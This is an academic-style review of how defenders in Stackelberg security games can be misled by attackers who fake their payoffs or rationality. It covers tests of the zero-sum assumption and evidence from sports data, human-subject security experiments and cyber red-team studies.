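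Nguyen and Xu also show that the result fails outside security games. In a game where two people want to meet but prefer different venues, the follower does best to pretend that he will go to his favourite venue regardless. The leader then has to join him, and the follower gets a payoff of 2, compared with 4/3 if he poses as a zero-sum opponent.

This undermines a natural argument for the zero-sum assumption, that the attacker's past behaviour fits it. If a strategic attacker gains by looking like a zero-sum opponent, such behaviour is weak evidence that he is one. Suppose the defender thinks that 20% of attackers are truly zero-sum and that half of the others would pose as such. Seeing behaviour that fits a zero-sum objective perfectly then raises the probability that the attacker has one from 20% to only about 33%. Behaviour that clearly doesn't fit is stronger evidence that he isn't zero-sum,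 because under these assumptions he had no reason to fake it.

Nguyen and Xu prove that an attacker cannot gain by lying in a zero-sum game. If the game is not zero-sum but the defender assumes it is, the attacker doesn't need to lie. The defender will take his payoffs to be the negatives of her own and play her maximin strategy, which is also what his best deception would have led her to play. This strategy still guarantees her a minimum payoff, but she gains nothing from trying to learn his payoffs.

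An attacker can also mislead a defender who never tries to infer payoffs. In *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024), the leader sees only her own rewards and gradually learns which action earns her the most reward. If the follower always responds to each action in the same way, she learns the best action against those responses, so he can choose responses that lead her to the action he wants.

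### Making lies less profitable

The defender in Gan and colleagues' model is easy to exploit because she always plays the coverage that is best against the type she has learned. In their two-target example, suppose she instead responds to an apparently zero-sum attacker by covering A 50% of the time and B 49% of the time. A real zero-sum attacker would attack B, so the impostor has to do the same or reveal his deception. He gets 0.51, less than the 0.75 he would get by being honest.

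They generalise this into a *policy*, a rule that the defender announces in advance and that fixes her response to every type she might learn. The attacker then chooses which type to imitate. For each true type, they divide her payoff by what she would have got from an honest attacker of that type, after shifting her payoffs so that none is negative. The lowest of these ratios is the policy's efficiency. They don't use her worst-case payoff because no policy gives her more than her maximin payoff against a true zero-sum attacker, so many policies would get the same score. For a finite list of types, they can compute the most efficient policy quickly, and it makes honesty optimal for every type. In general Stackelberg games, this problem is NP-hard, so a fast method probably doesn't exist.

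Even in a small game, a policy can't always remove the incentive to lie without a loss to the defender. In the two-target example, slightly reducing the coverage of B works because the defender knows that any impostor prefers A. If the list of possible attackers also includes one who values B at 3 and A at 1, that reduction helps him. Whichever target she steers the apparent zero-sum attacker towards, an impostor who prefers it can earn at least 3/2. No policy then has an efficiency above 2/3, which she gets by ignoring the lies.

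Gan and colleagues got better results in simulations of larger random games, for instance with 50 targets, 10 resources and 100 possible attacker types. When they drew all the types at random, the defender lost very little by ignoring manipulation. When they added the zero-sum type to the list, she lost much more by ignoring it, but the best policy sometimes recovered nearly everything she would have got from honest attackers. Manipulation is therefore most dangerous when the defender finds a zero-sum opponent plausible, as many security analysts do.

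For an infinite or unknown list of types, they propose a heuristic based on quantal response. The defender plays the usual Stackelberg coverage for the type she has learned. If this type is indifferent among several targets, she makes tiny changes in coverage to steer the attacker towards one of them, chosen at random but weighted towards targets where an attack hurts her less. An honest attacker doesn't mind because he is indifferent among these targets, but a liar sometimes has to attack one he doesn't want. In the two-target example, the impostor has to attack B half the time, so his average payoff falls from 3/2 to 1. He keeps lying because this is still more than the 3/4 he would get by being honest. In the simulations with the zero-sum type, the heuristic usually did better than ignoring manipulation but worse than the best policy.

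An attacker can also fake his degree of rationality. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, in *Decoding the Imitation Security Game*, study a defender who knows the attacker's payoffs but estimates his rationality parameter λ from his attacks. They give this example with one patrol:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender, if covered | 10 | 1 |
| Defender, if uncovered | −20 | −100 |
| Attacker, if covered | 1 | −1 |
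| Attacker, if uncovered | 10 | 0 |

Against a rational attacker, the defender always covers target 1. He attacks it anyway, because even a failed attack there is worth more to him than target 2. He gets 1 and she gets 10. If he attacks at random instead, she concludes that λ = 0 and moves the patrol to target 2 to avoid losing 100. He then averages 4.5 and she averages −9.5. A low estimate of λ may therefore mean that the attacker is deliberately acting at random rather than being careless.

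Their remedy is again for the defender to commit to a response for each λ she might learn. She chooses a coverage that suits her for the λ she wants the attacker to display, and for every other λ she threatens the coverage that gives him the lowest payoff. In their simulations, this greatly reduced her losses and pushed his displayed λ close to the maximum allowed. Without it, he did best to display a low λ. His gains from faking also shrank as the games came closer to zero-sum, and they prove that he gains nothing when the game is exactly zero-sum.

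But the threat works only if the defender never has to carry it out. In the example, she would cover target 1 even when λ appears to be 0, to deter a rational attacker from behaving randomly. If she met someone who really attacked at random, she would average −45, compared with −9.5 if she covered target 2. The remedy is therefore risky for rangers or police, who probably face both careless and cunning attackers.

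### What a lie costs the attacker

Gan and colleagues ignore what the attacker loses by lying while the defender learns, because they argue that learning is quick and the attacker benefits from the result for a long time. We can check this with the two-target example. Suppose the defender searches for the attacker's switching point by repeated halving and stops after ten attacks. An honest attacker gets a total payoff of about 8.5 during the search. To look like a zero-sum attacker, he has to attack B whenever it has less coverage than A, even when A would give him a higher payoff, and his total falls to about 6.5. After the search, the lie gives him an extra 3/4 with every attack, so he recovers the loss of 2 after three more attacks. Lying is therefore worthwhile for a smuggler who makes a run every week, but not for a group that rarely attacks.

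In *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2019) model an attacker who sacrifices some immediate payoff with every misleading attack. The defender knows the possible attacker types and their initial probabilities. The researchers solved random games with two or three rounds in which both sides move simultaneously. The attacker lied most when the defender was initially unsure of his type, since a single attack does little to change a firm belief. He also lied more when there were more targets, and less when she had nearly enough resources to cover them all. He gained a lot by lying if she assumed his attacks were honest, but most of that gain disappeared if she allowed for deception when updating her beliefs.

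They also found a case in which the attacker doesn't need to lie. The game has two targets, two attacker types and one resource, and the defender commits to a definite coverage in each round. For both players, every success has a positive payoff and every failure a negative one. Under these conditions, there is an equilibrium in which the attacker always chooses the target that is best for him at that moment. This supports the usual assumption of an honest attacker in this simple setting, but they leave games with more targets or types to future work.

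Gan and colleagues also make the simplifying assumption that the attacker never drops his disguise. This is a mild assumption when the maximin coverage of every target is strictly between 0 and 1, because he can then attack the target he prefers and still look like a zero-sum opponent. In that case, the disguise lowers his payoff again only if the defender keeps changing her coverage. Suppose she spends half her time covering A with probability 51% and B with probability 49%. The attacker must attack B during those periods to keep his disguise, and his average payoff falls to about 1. He would still keep it, since he would earn only 3/4 by being honest. When some target's maximin coverage is 0 or 1, the disguise may require him to attack a target that is not his best choice. He might then be tempted to take the larger payoff once, but this would alert the defender.

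A more serious limitation is that the attacker has to know the defender's payoffs to imitate their exact opposite. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) shows that a follower with this knowledge can efficiently compute nearly optimal fake payoffs, without a fixed list of types to choose from. In *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023), the follower starts without this knowledge. He first learns how the leader reacts to different behaviour, then uses this to exploit her. This makes sense only if he is more patient than she is, and it adds another period of attacks that lower his payoff before the deception starts to benefit him.

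All these models also have a single attacker, who bears the losses from deception and gets the benefits. If a hundred poachers work independently in the same park, one who sets snares in a poor area to mislead the rangers is the only one who catches less as a result, while the other ninety-nine share the benefit. Each poacher would therefore do better to leave the deception to someone else. This makes faking a greater concern with one well-organised group that attacks often than with many unconnected offenders.

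## Testing whether the opponent is zero-sum

Analysts usually adopt the zero-sum assumption before they look at the data, but they can test its predictions if they have good records of attacks and patrols.

### Comparing attacks with exposure

If failed attacks are worth 0 to the attacker everywhere, then in a zero-sum equilibrium each target's share of the attacks equals its share of the exposure. An analyst who knows the coverage can therefore predict the attacks without knowing any payoffs. In the game with two patrols, where the defender's losses are 4, 3 and 2 and the attacker's values are 2, 3 and 4, the defender covers the targets with probabilities 7/13, 9/13 and 10/13.

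| Share of attacks | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum prediction | 6/13 | 4/13 | 3/13 |
| Actual attacker | 3/13 | 4/13 | 6/13 |

Suppose the analyst is choosing between these two rows. An attack on target 3 doubles the odds in favour of the second row, an attack on target 1 halves them, and an attack on target 2 leaves them alone. Evidence of this kind adds up if we take logarithms, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. When the second row is true, the average evidence per attack is

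(6/13) ln 2 − (3/13) ln 2 = (3/13) × 0.693 = 0.16 nats.

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rows. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, so at 0.16 nats per attack, the analyst needs about 19 attacks.

Because the sample is so small, the odds will have reached 20 to 1 after 19 attacks only about half the time. A 95% chance of reaching them takes about 65 attacks. An exact reversal of values is also unusually easy to detect. If the attacker valued the targets at 4, 3 and 2.5, each attack would provide only 0.006 nats of evidence, and the analyst would need about 490 attacks. In practice, analysts also have to estimate the coverage from patrol records. Real attacks come in campaigns, so ten break-ins that one gang planned together are closer to one observation than to ten.

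Passing the test is weak evidence too, since a strategic attacker may pose as a zero-sum opponent.

### How much a zero-sum game can explain

The comparison above requires knowing what a failed attack is worth. Without that knowledge, the analyst can still test whether any zero-sum game would explain the record. Ziani, Chandrasekaran and Ligett, in *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016), turn this question into a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve quickly even when it is large.

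Their observer watches several versions of one underlying game, for instance in different cities or seasons, whose payoffs differ slightly. In version k, the observer sees the probability e(i, j) of every pair of actions. The players are in a correlated equilibrium, which allows them to coordinate through a shared signal and includes every Nash equilibrium as a special case. If G(i, j) is the first player's payoff in that version, then for every action i he uses and every alternative i′,

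Σ_j e(i, j) G(i, j) ≥ Σ_j e(i, j) G(i′, j).

As in Kuleshov and Schrijvers' method, these conditions are linear in the unknown payoffs. The program looks for an underlying game, and a payoff table for each version, that satisfy all the conditions while keeping the versions as close to the underlying game as possible. The remaining distance, δ, measures how badly the model fits. To test the zero-sum assumption, the observer adds the requirement that the two players' payoffs sum to zero in every outcome and solves again. If the smallest δ is now larger than the payoffs could plausibly have varied, no zero-sum game explains the play.

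The same program handles other classes of game with different additions.

| Class of game | What the observer adds |
|---|---|
| Zero-sum | The payoffs cancel in every outcome |
| Potential game | One function tracks what each player gains by switching |
| Payoffs built from known features | The feature weights become the unknowns |
| Many players, compact description | The linear conditions of Kuleshov and Schrijvers |
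| Cournot competition, where firms choose how much to produce | Each firm's costs follow a convex polynomial |

The test can never reject the zero-sum assumption from behaviour alone, because a game in which every payoff is zero is zero-sum and fits any record. Ziani and colleagues therefore give the observer one of two further kinds of information: the average payoff each player earned in each version, or known changes to the payoffs, such as a new tax. They also show that an observer who has the average payoffs can closely recover the underlying game. To do so, he needs as many sufficiently different equilibria as there are pairs of actions, which is nine for three targets and three deployments.

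They tried the zero-sum test on 500 simulated observations of a game in which two firms decide whether to enter a market. They measured the departure from zero-sum by adding the two firms' payoffs in each outcome and totalling the absolute values of these sums. In their main example, a firm earns 5 if it enters alone and loses 10 if both enter, so the true total is 30. No game with a total below 21 could explain the play when the observer saw average payoffs, and none with a total below 15 could when the observer knew the payoff changes. The method gives a lower bound on the departure, and here the bound was well below the true total. The example was also easy, because both firms badly want to avoid entering together.

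In their Cournot simulations, where the form of the game was known, more data quickly narrowed the range of costs consistent with the observed play. With ten firms, the width of that range fell from about a third of the true cost after one observation to under 1% after a hundred.

### Shared interests and one-sided changes

In a zero-sum game, no outcome is better for both players than another. A single case in which both sides work towards the same outcome therefore counts against the zero-sum assumption. A ransom payment may be such a case, but it is hard to show that both sides preferred it to the alternatives they had.

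Lee (2012), in *The testable implications of zero-sum games*, looks for signs of shared interests using only the players' choices. Suppose we observe which pairs of actions two players settle on when different sets of actions are available, and some game explains these pairs as Nash equilibria. Lee proves that a zero-sum game can explain them if they meet one further condition, *interchangeability*. This requires that combining one player's action from any observed pair with the other player's action from another gives a pair that also occurs. For example, smugglers might sometimes use the north road while the police watch the south road, and sometimes the reverse, but the two never meet. These observations fail the condition, which suggests a tacit arrangement. Most security games have no such settled pairs, because each side keeps randomising, so the condition will rarely help.

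Changes that affect only one side's payoffs are more widely useful. They can show that the zero-sum game is wrong even though it fitted the reversed attacker perfectly when his payoffs for failed attacks were unknown. Suppose a new fence lowers the attacker's payoff from every attempt on target 3 by 1 but doesn't change the defender's losses. The analyst subtracts this known amount from the attacker's payoffs for target 3 in the fitted game and computes the new equilibrium.

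| Coverage | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fence | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| After, against the real attacker | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| After, according to the zero-sum fit | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The zero-sum assumption no longer fits perfectly. About 130 nights of patrol records would give odds of 20 to 1 against it, or about 800 nights if the analyst doesn't know how large the stakes are compared with the cost of the fence. All the evidence comes from the patrols, because the fence did not change the defender's losses and the attack shares are therefore the same in both cases.

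### What else a failed test can mean

Each of these tests checks four assumptions together: that the attacker has the supposed objective, that he pursues it well, that he knows the coverage, and that the log is complete. If the prediction fails, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the failure does not show which. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem.

The test can wrongly reject the zero-sum assumption when the attacker is careless. In the zero-sum game with values of 4, 3 and 2, an attacker with a rationality parameter of 1 spreads his attacks almost evenly despite the targets' unequal exposure. Fewer than a hundred attacks would usually give odds of 20 to 1 against the zero-sum prediction. An attacker whose outdated information leads him to believe that all three targets are equally protected also fails the test, because he attacks target 1 every time.

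Missing records cause a similar error. Suppose both sides play the same game perfectly, but the log contains only attacks that ran into a patrol. The recorded shares are then 0.28, 0.33 and 0.39 instead of 0.23, 0.31 and 0.46, and about 260 recorded attacks would give odds of 20 to 1 for the wrong conclusion. An analyst who knows about the missing records can easily correct this error by dividing each count by the target's coverage. Carelessness and wrong beliefs are harder to correct for because the analyst can't observe them directly.

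### Sports in which the objective is known

Researchers can use sport to measure how often players fail such tests when their interests really are opposed. In tennis, either the server or the receiver wins each point, so their chances of winning it always add up to one. The server aims left or right, and the receiver guesses which side to favour. In equilibrium, the server wins equally often in both directions. The receiver's guessing makes the two rates equal, just as the defender's patrols equalise an attacker's payoffs.

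Early studies found that professionals came close to this, but their samples were small. *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) lists about 3,000 serves in the first tennis study, from 2001, and 459 and 1,417 kicks in two studies of football penalties. If a server wins about 65% of points, 3,000 serves are enough to reliably detect a difference in win rate between left and right only if it is at least about 5 percentage points. Detecting a difference of 1 percentage point takes about 70,000 serves.

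Gauriot and colleagues used 465,262 tennis serves from 3,172 matches. On first serves from the right-hand side of the court, men won 65.0% of points when they served left and 64.7% when they served right. Even with this much data, the men's results were consistent with the equal win rates that equilibrium predicts. The women's fitted less well. The test has a random element, so the researchers ran it 10,000 times on the same data, and it rejected equal win rates on women's first serves in 45% of the runs. The misfit came from matches in which the receiver ranked in the lower half, while better receivers equalised the server's chances. For students in a classic laboratory game, the same test rejected equal win rates in every run, with only 5,250 decisions. Both men and women chose serve directions that depended partly on their previous serves, which equilibrium in this model rules out.

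Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, reached the opposite conclusion. They studied particular pairs of players from a collection of 548,302 recorded serves, and included serves aimed at the receiver's body. They also allowed a player's success to depend on the direction of recent serves, and calculated the chance of winning a whole service game instead of a single point. Small advantages add up over a game, so a server who raises his chance on each point from 50% to 55% raises his chance of winning the game to about 62%. They rejected equilibrium for all 99 combinations of server, receiver and court surface that they tested. They estimated that Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% if Djokovic did not adapt.

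The two results are compatible. Win rates can be nearly equal on average over thousands of matches and still differ between situations for a given pair. Anderson and colleagues attribute the failure to players' wrong beliefs about their own strengths and their opponents'. Nadal clearly wanted to win. This matters for security because an analyst who saw the same record without knowing the game, and who assumed good play, would have had to invent a different objective for him.

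Results from penalty kicks are similar. *Game Plan* (2020) repeated the 1,417-kick study with 12,399 kicks from 2011 to 2017. Goalkeepers dived to the kicker's less natural side 38.5% of the time, compared with 40.8% in equilibrium. Neither side could have changed the chance of a goal by more than 0.4 percentage points by playing differently. These are averages over many players, and as *Stop Guessing* (2025) notes, the equilibrium mix depends on the players' styles, so individual mistakes may cancel out. *Testing mixed strategies in the field* (Sentana, 2025) avoided this problem by having junior players face the same opponents repeatedly, and its results were also consistent with theory.

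Even in football, a penalty kicker may care about more than scoring. Uribe, Sanders and colleagues, in *Do Behavioral Considerations Cloud Penalty-Kick Location Optimization in Professional Soccer*, found that kickers avoid spots where they might miss the goal, even when those spots offer a better chance of scoring. The University of Reading's *Penalty-takers prioritise perception, winning study suggests* (2025) reports that, across 536 kicks, this caution led to three more shots on target but one fewer goal per 100 penalties. The researchers conclude that players care about looking competent. If so, a kicker prefers a save to a miss while the goalkeeper's team gains equally from both, and the game is not exactly zero-sum. But kickers who overestimated their risk of missing would aim in the same places, so the kicks alone can't show whether kickers are protecting their image or misjudging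 the risk.

In these studies, professionals who have practised for years against known opponents, with immediate feedback, still depart from equilibrium in ways that a sensitive test can detect. Most attackers have less practice and poorer information. Their departures from equilibrium are therefore good evidence of a different objective only if they are clearly larger than those of people playing a game known to be zero-sum, or are of a kind that mistakes can't explain.

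### Updating inside a wrong model

If a defender considers only zero-sum models and never tests that assumption, more data can only lead her to the zero-sum model that fits best, even if the attacker's objective is not zero-sum. Her belief about the attacker then determines her coverage, which influences the attacks she sees, and she uses those attacks to update her belief.

A *Berk-Nash equilibrium* is a resting point of this process. Each player's strategy is the best one given her beliefs, and she places all her belief in the model, among those she considers, with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from what she observes. A Nash equilibrium requires the beliefs to be true. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024) applies the concept of Berk-Nash equilibrium to network defence, in a chapter on defenders who revise their conjectures while responding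 to a persistent intruder.

For example, suppose the reversed attacker responds to the defender's coverage with a rationality parameter of 1, which she knows. She has never assigned numbers to her own losses, and she considers two zero-sum models. Both sides value the targets at 4, 3 and 2 in the first model, and at 3 each in the second. If she believes the second, her best plan is to cover every target two-thirds of the time.

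| Share of attacks under equal coverage | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Model with values 4, 3 and 2 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Model with values 3, 3 and 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Neither model is right, but the second is closer, and after about 27 attacks the odds are 20 to 1 in its favour. The defender would still have come to favour the second model if she had started out believing the first and chosen her coverage accordingly. She therefore ends up believing that all the targets matter equally, which is false for both players, and rejects the first model, which described her own losses correctly.

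The mistake does little harm to her patrols, because she loses only about 2% more per attack with equal coverage than with the best coverage. It would do more harm if she used the same belief to decide which target to rebuild or insure. Further attacks will strengthen her mistaken belief unless she adds a model in which the attacker's values differ from her losses. If her list included the true attacker, a little over 80 attacks would give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of that model.

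## What experiments with human attackers show

Researchers usually set the payoffs in an experiment, so they know the attacker's objective and can measure how well people pursue it. An analyst with only an attack log cannot do this. But the experiment doesn't show what real attackers want, because a participant who is paid a cent per point is trying to score points.

### Security games played for money

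In *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) used an online game with eight gates, modelled on the terminals of Los Angeles International Airport. Each participant chose one gate to attack, knowing that guards protected three of them. The screen showed the probability of a guard at each gate and what both sides stood to gain or lose there. The researchers tested ten defender strategies in each of seven games, with at least 80 people facing each combination. Participants earned 50 cents plus a cent per point, and learned their results only at the end.

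Participants missed the gate with the highest average payoff in 67% of their choices, compared with the 87.5% expected from random guessing. Prospect theory, a standard psychological account of risky choice in which people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, did slightly worse, with 71% of choices missing its prediction. Under quantal response, as under perfect rationality, the most likely choice is the gate with the highest average payoff, so the two models missed equally often. But quantal response predicted the spread of choices over the gates much better. The distance between predicted and actual shares was about 0.22 for quantal response and 0.76 for perfect rationality, where 0 is a perfect match. Yang and colleagues used rationality parameters of 0.55 and 0.76 for payoffs between −10 and 10. These correspond to 11 and 15 for payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, within the range that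 Wu and colleagues cite.

Some of the misses barely lowered participants' average payoff. In one game, the coverage gave all eight gates nearly the same average payoff, and 90 people chose as follows.

| Gate | Reward | Penalty | Coverage | Average payoff | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −10 | 0.42 | 1.02 | 13% |
| 2 | 8 | −1 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 11% |
| 3 | 2 | −10 | 0.08 | 1.04 | 4% |
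| 4 | 9 | −8 | 0.47 | 1.01 | 3% |
| 5 | 10 | −4 | 0.64 | 1.04 | 16% |
| 6 | 1 | −10 | 0 | 1.00 | 8% |
| 7 | 10 | −5 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 18% |
| 8 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 1.00 | 27% |

Quantal response predicts that about 12.5% of attackers will choose each gate. Gates 6 and 8 never had a guard, and both paid 1 point. Yet 24 people chose gate 8 and only 7 chose gate 6, perhaps because gate 6's penalty of −10 put them off even though they could never incur it. An analyst who assumed quantal response with λ = 0.76 would conclude that gate 8 was worth 1.6 points more to the attackers than gate 6.

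Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, proposed a model that allows for this kind of mistake. It keeps the quantal response formula but replaces λ times the average payoff with a "subjective utility" that weights coverage, reward and penalty separately. From 33 people's choices in ten games, they estimated it as

−9.85 × coverage + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty.

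They then tested the new model's predictions on 100 other games. A standard statistical test found a significant misfit in 49% of them, compared with 92% for ordinary quantal response. In the game above, the new model predicts 2.9 times as many attacks on gate 8 as on gate 6, close to the actual ratio of 3.4. But it predicts that 53% of people would choose gate 8, about twice the actual share.

Participants could also see the defender's payoffs, so Nguyen and colleagues added her reward and penalty to the model. An attacker who wanted to hurt her would give both negative weights. The estimated weights were small and positive, 0.07 and 0.09, and the larger model fitted only 44% of the games. These participants showed no sign of treating the game as zero-sum, which is unsurprising because they were not paid to hurt the defender.

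Most of the project's 547 participants were online workers, but 27 were current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. These experts were somewhat more rational, with a λ of 0.91 against 0.77 for the online workers. They also gave the penalty more weight relative to the reward, 0.65 to 1 instead of 0.41 to 1. Their choices were still far from those of a perfect maximiser.

### What an analyst would infer from these choices

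Suppose attackers follow the estimated weights exactly. An analyst who doesn't know the payoffs at each gate watches them under several coverages and assumes that they respond to average payoffs with λ = 0.76. Under that assumption, each extra percentage point of coverage lowers an attacker's average payoff at a gate by 1% of the gap between the payoffs for success and capture, so extra guards deter him most where that gap is largest. Under the estimated weights, however, extra coverage has the same effect at every gate. The analyst therefore infers the same gap everywhere, 9.85/0.76, or about 13 points.

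The table below shows the results he would get for two gates with the same reward but different penalties. A constant shared by all the gates can't be inferred from attack data, so here it is set to make his estimate for success at gate A correct.

| | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| True payoff from success | 8 | 8 |
| True payoff from capture | −1 | −10 |
| Inferred payoff from success | 8 | 6.2 |
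| Inferred payoff from capture | −5.0 | −6.7 |

He would wrongly conclude that the attackers prefer what is behind gate A, and that being caught there is almost as bad for them as being caught at gate B. More data would not help, because his model reproduces their choices perfectly under every coverage.

The subjective-utility model can also produce false preferences. De Nittis and Trovò (2018), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*, describe experiments with simulated poaching in which the estimated weight on coverage was positive every time, which would mean that poachers preferred areas with more ranger coverage. In fact, participants attacked areas with moderate to very low coverage. The researchers replaced coverage with an S-shaped function of it, which implies that people underweight low and medium probabilities of capture and overweight high ones, the reverse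 of what prospect theory predicts. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* also finds that people distort probabilities in a way that contradicts prospect theory, so an analyst can't simply use that theory to correct the model.

### Changing what hackers and analysts earn

Maqbool, Makhijani and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Motivation*, varied the payoffs themselves. In each round of their game, a hacker decides whether to attack and an analyst decides whether to defend. The basic version has these payoffs:

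| | Analyst defends | Analyst does not defend |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker attacks | Hacker −10, analyst +5 | Hacker +5, analyst −5 |
| Hacker does not attack | Hacker 0, analyst −5 | Hacker 0, analyst 0 |

The rewards for success are equal, but even this version is not zero-sum, because the analyst loses 5 for a false alarm and the hacker gains nothing. In a second version, the hacker's reward for an undetected attack was ten times as large. In a third, the analyst's reward for stopping an attack was ten times as large instead. Each version had 26 participants, half playing as hackers and half as analysts, all against opponents that followed the equilibrium frequencies.

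In equilibrium, a change in one side's rewards alters only the other side's behaviour. The larger reward for hackers should leave the attack rate at 1/3 and raise the defence rate from 1/3 to 5/6. The larger reward for analysts should cut the attack rate from 1/3 to 1/12 and leave the defence rate unchanged. Maqbool and colleagues report that the larger rewards made people attack and defend less than in the basic version, and that rewarding hackers led analysts to depart significantly from their optimal defence rate.

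These results are hard to interpret. A participant whose reward rose also faced a different opponent, because the equilibrium frequencies had changed. Hackers with the larger reward met defences in 5/6 of rounds instead of 1/3, which could easily have discouraged them. Participants also had no financial reason to attack at the equilibrium rate, because against an equilibrium opponent their expected payoff was the same whatever they did. Maqbool, Aggarwal and colleagues (2020), who include some of the same researchers, describe the 2017 result the other way round in *Cyber Security*, with higher rewards leading to more attacks and more defences.

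The 2020 experiment is more informative because people played against each other, in 25 pairs per condition, for 50 rounds. The hackers' payoffs stayed the same throughout. The analyst lost 50 points instead of 5 for a false alarm in one condition and for a missed attack in another.

| | Basic payoffs | Costly false alarms | Costly misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack rate in equilibrium | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
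| Actual attack rate | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Defence rate in equilibrium | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Actual defence rate | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Hacker's cost of capture, inferred from defence rate | 5.9 | 11.1 | 3.1 |

The hackers' attack rates changed when only the analysts' payoffs changed. This supports the idea that attack rates carry information about the defender's payoffs, but the change was much smaller than it would be in equilibrium. Someone who assumed equilibrium would infer from the attack rates that analysts lost about 8 points for a false alarm and about 11 for a miss, when they really lost 50 for each. The same assumption leads to errors about the hackers (last row of the table). They always lost 10 points when captured, but the loss inferred from the defence rate is more than three times as large in the second condition as in the third.

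Maqbool and colleagues explain the behaviour with a model in which players favour the actions that have recently worked best. The participants were engineering students playing for very little money; a 50-point penalty was worth 0.3 cents. Larger stakes might have made them play more carefully.

### Skilled attackers on simulated networks

Other experiments use professional attackers and realistic computer networks. In *The Tularosa study*, Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues had professional "red teamers", who break into networks to test their security, attack test networks, some of which contained decoys (fake systems that look real). The researchers told only some participants that the network might contain deception, whether or not it had decoys. In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues analysed the results for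 138 participants and found that decoys affected attackers most when they had also been told of possible deception.

The warning changed attackers' beliefs but not their assigned goal. An analyst comparing the logs of warned and unwarned attackers could mistake this difference in beliefs for a difference in objectives if they assumed that both groups understood the network equally well. Decoys cause a similar problem, because an attack on a fake database shows what the attacker thought was there.

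The GAMBiT experiments tested for specific errors of judgement. They belong to ReSCIND, a programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA that aims to use attackers' psychological weaknesses against them. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) describes three rounds between July 2024 and March 2025, with 19, 20 and 20 skilled attackers. Each attacker spent two eight-hour days inside a private copy of a simulated company network with about 40 machines. They were told to explore it, find valuable assets and steal sensitive files, and these goals were updated every four hours. The researchers recorded keystrokes, commands and network alerts, and asked the attackers every hour what they were trying to do.

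In the first and third rounds, the network contained planted "triggers" for five biases. The second round had none and served as a control.

| Bias | Example of a trigger or the error it should cause |
|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Sticking with a risky shortcut, such as planted passwords, instead of a slower but more reliable method |
| Base-rate neglect | Assuming that any account whose name ends in "-adm" has administrator rights |
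| Availability | Opening files with memorable names that have no strategic value |
| Confirmation bias | Trying invalid login keys again and again and explaining away each failure |
| Sunk cost | Continuing to attack a protected file of little value because of the time already spent on it |

The paper mainly describes the data and does not report how much each trigger changed behaviour. Beltz and colleagues also cite another ReSCIND study, with 111 cyber experts, which found that 81% of the biases it examined from the traditional literature also appeared in cybersecurity tasks. That suggests expertise gives little protection against these biases, but it does not show how large the errors are in a long intrusion.

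In *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025) examined whether attackers' psychology predicted their tactics. They used 33 participants from the second and third rounds, who had completed questionnaires on reflective thinking, willingness to take risks, and resistance to positive and negative framing. A language-model system sorted the network alerts into 11 kinds of tactic and found 1,964 uses, 71% of them reconnaissance. More reflective attackers did less reconnaissance but more "lateral movement" from machine to machine inside the network. An increase of one standard deviation in reflective thinking was associated with an estimated 2.3 times as much lateral movement. Attackers more willing to take risks did more to gain initial access and to collect data.

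All the participants had the same kind of assignment, but an analyst with only the logs might conclude that the reflective attackers wanted to reach a particular machine and the risk-takers wanted as much data as possible.

The evidence for these individual links is weaker than it looks. The counts varied 3.64 times as much as the statistical model allows, which normally makes standard errors too small, here by a factor of about 1.9. Kim and colleagues write that the extra variation makes their tests too cautious, but it normally makes them too lenient. After a rough correction, none of the 12 individual links they report is significant at the 5% level. The overall associations of tactics with reflective thinking and with resistance to positive framing remain significant, while those with risk-taking and negative framing do not.

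Kim and colleagues also found no significant effect of the triggers or of expertise, and suggest that psychology matters more than training. But their model allows triggers and expertise to change only an attacker's total activity, not the mix of tactics, so the result doesn't rule out that the triggers led attackers to switch tactics.

### When a bias looks like a preference

Suppose an attacker gains 4 from success and loses 2 if caught, but feels losses 2.25 times as strongly as gains, a typical figure in the research that Yang and colleagues draw on. If we ignore any other distortion, he will make the same choices as an unbiased attacker who loses 4.5 if caught. An analyst who knows what success is worth and assumes no bias will therefore infer a loss of 4.5 instead of 2. If the analyst also assumes that the game is zero-sum, they will conclude that the defender gains 4.5 from each capture,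 so the attacker's bias will lead them to misjudge the defender's payoffs too.

A sunk-cost bias creates a false preference in a different way. An intruder might have spent six hours on a file worth 1 to him when he could switch to a file worth 3 with the same chance of success in the time left. If he stays, the analyst will infer that the first file is worth at least 3 to him. In his next intrusion, he may go straight for the other file because he has not yet invested anything in either.

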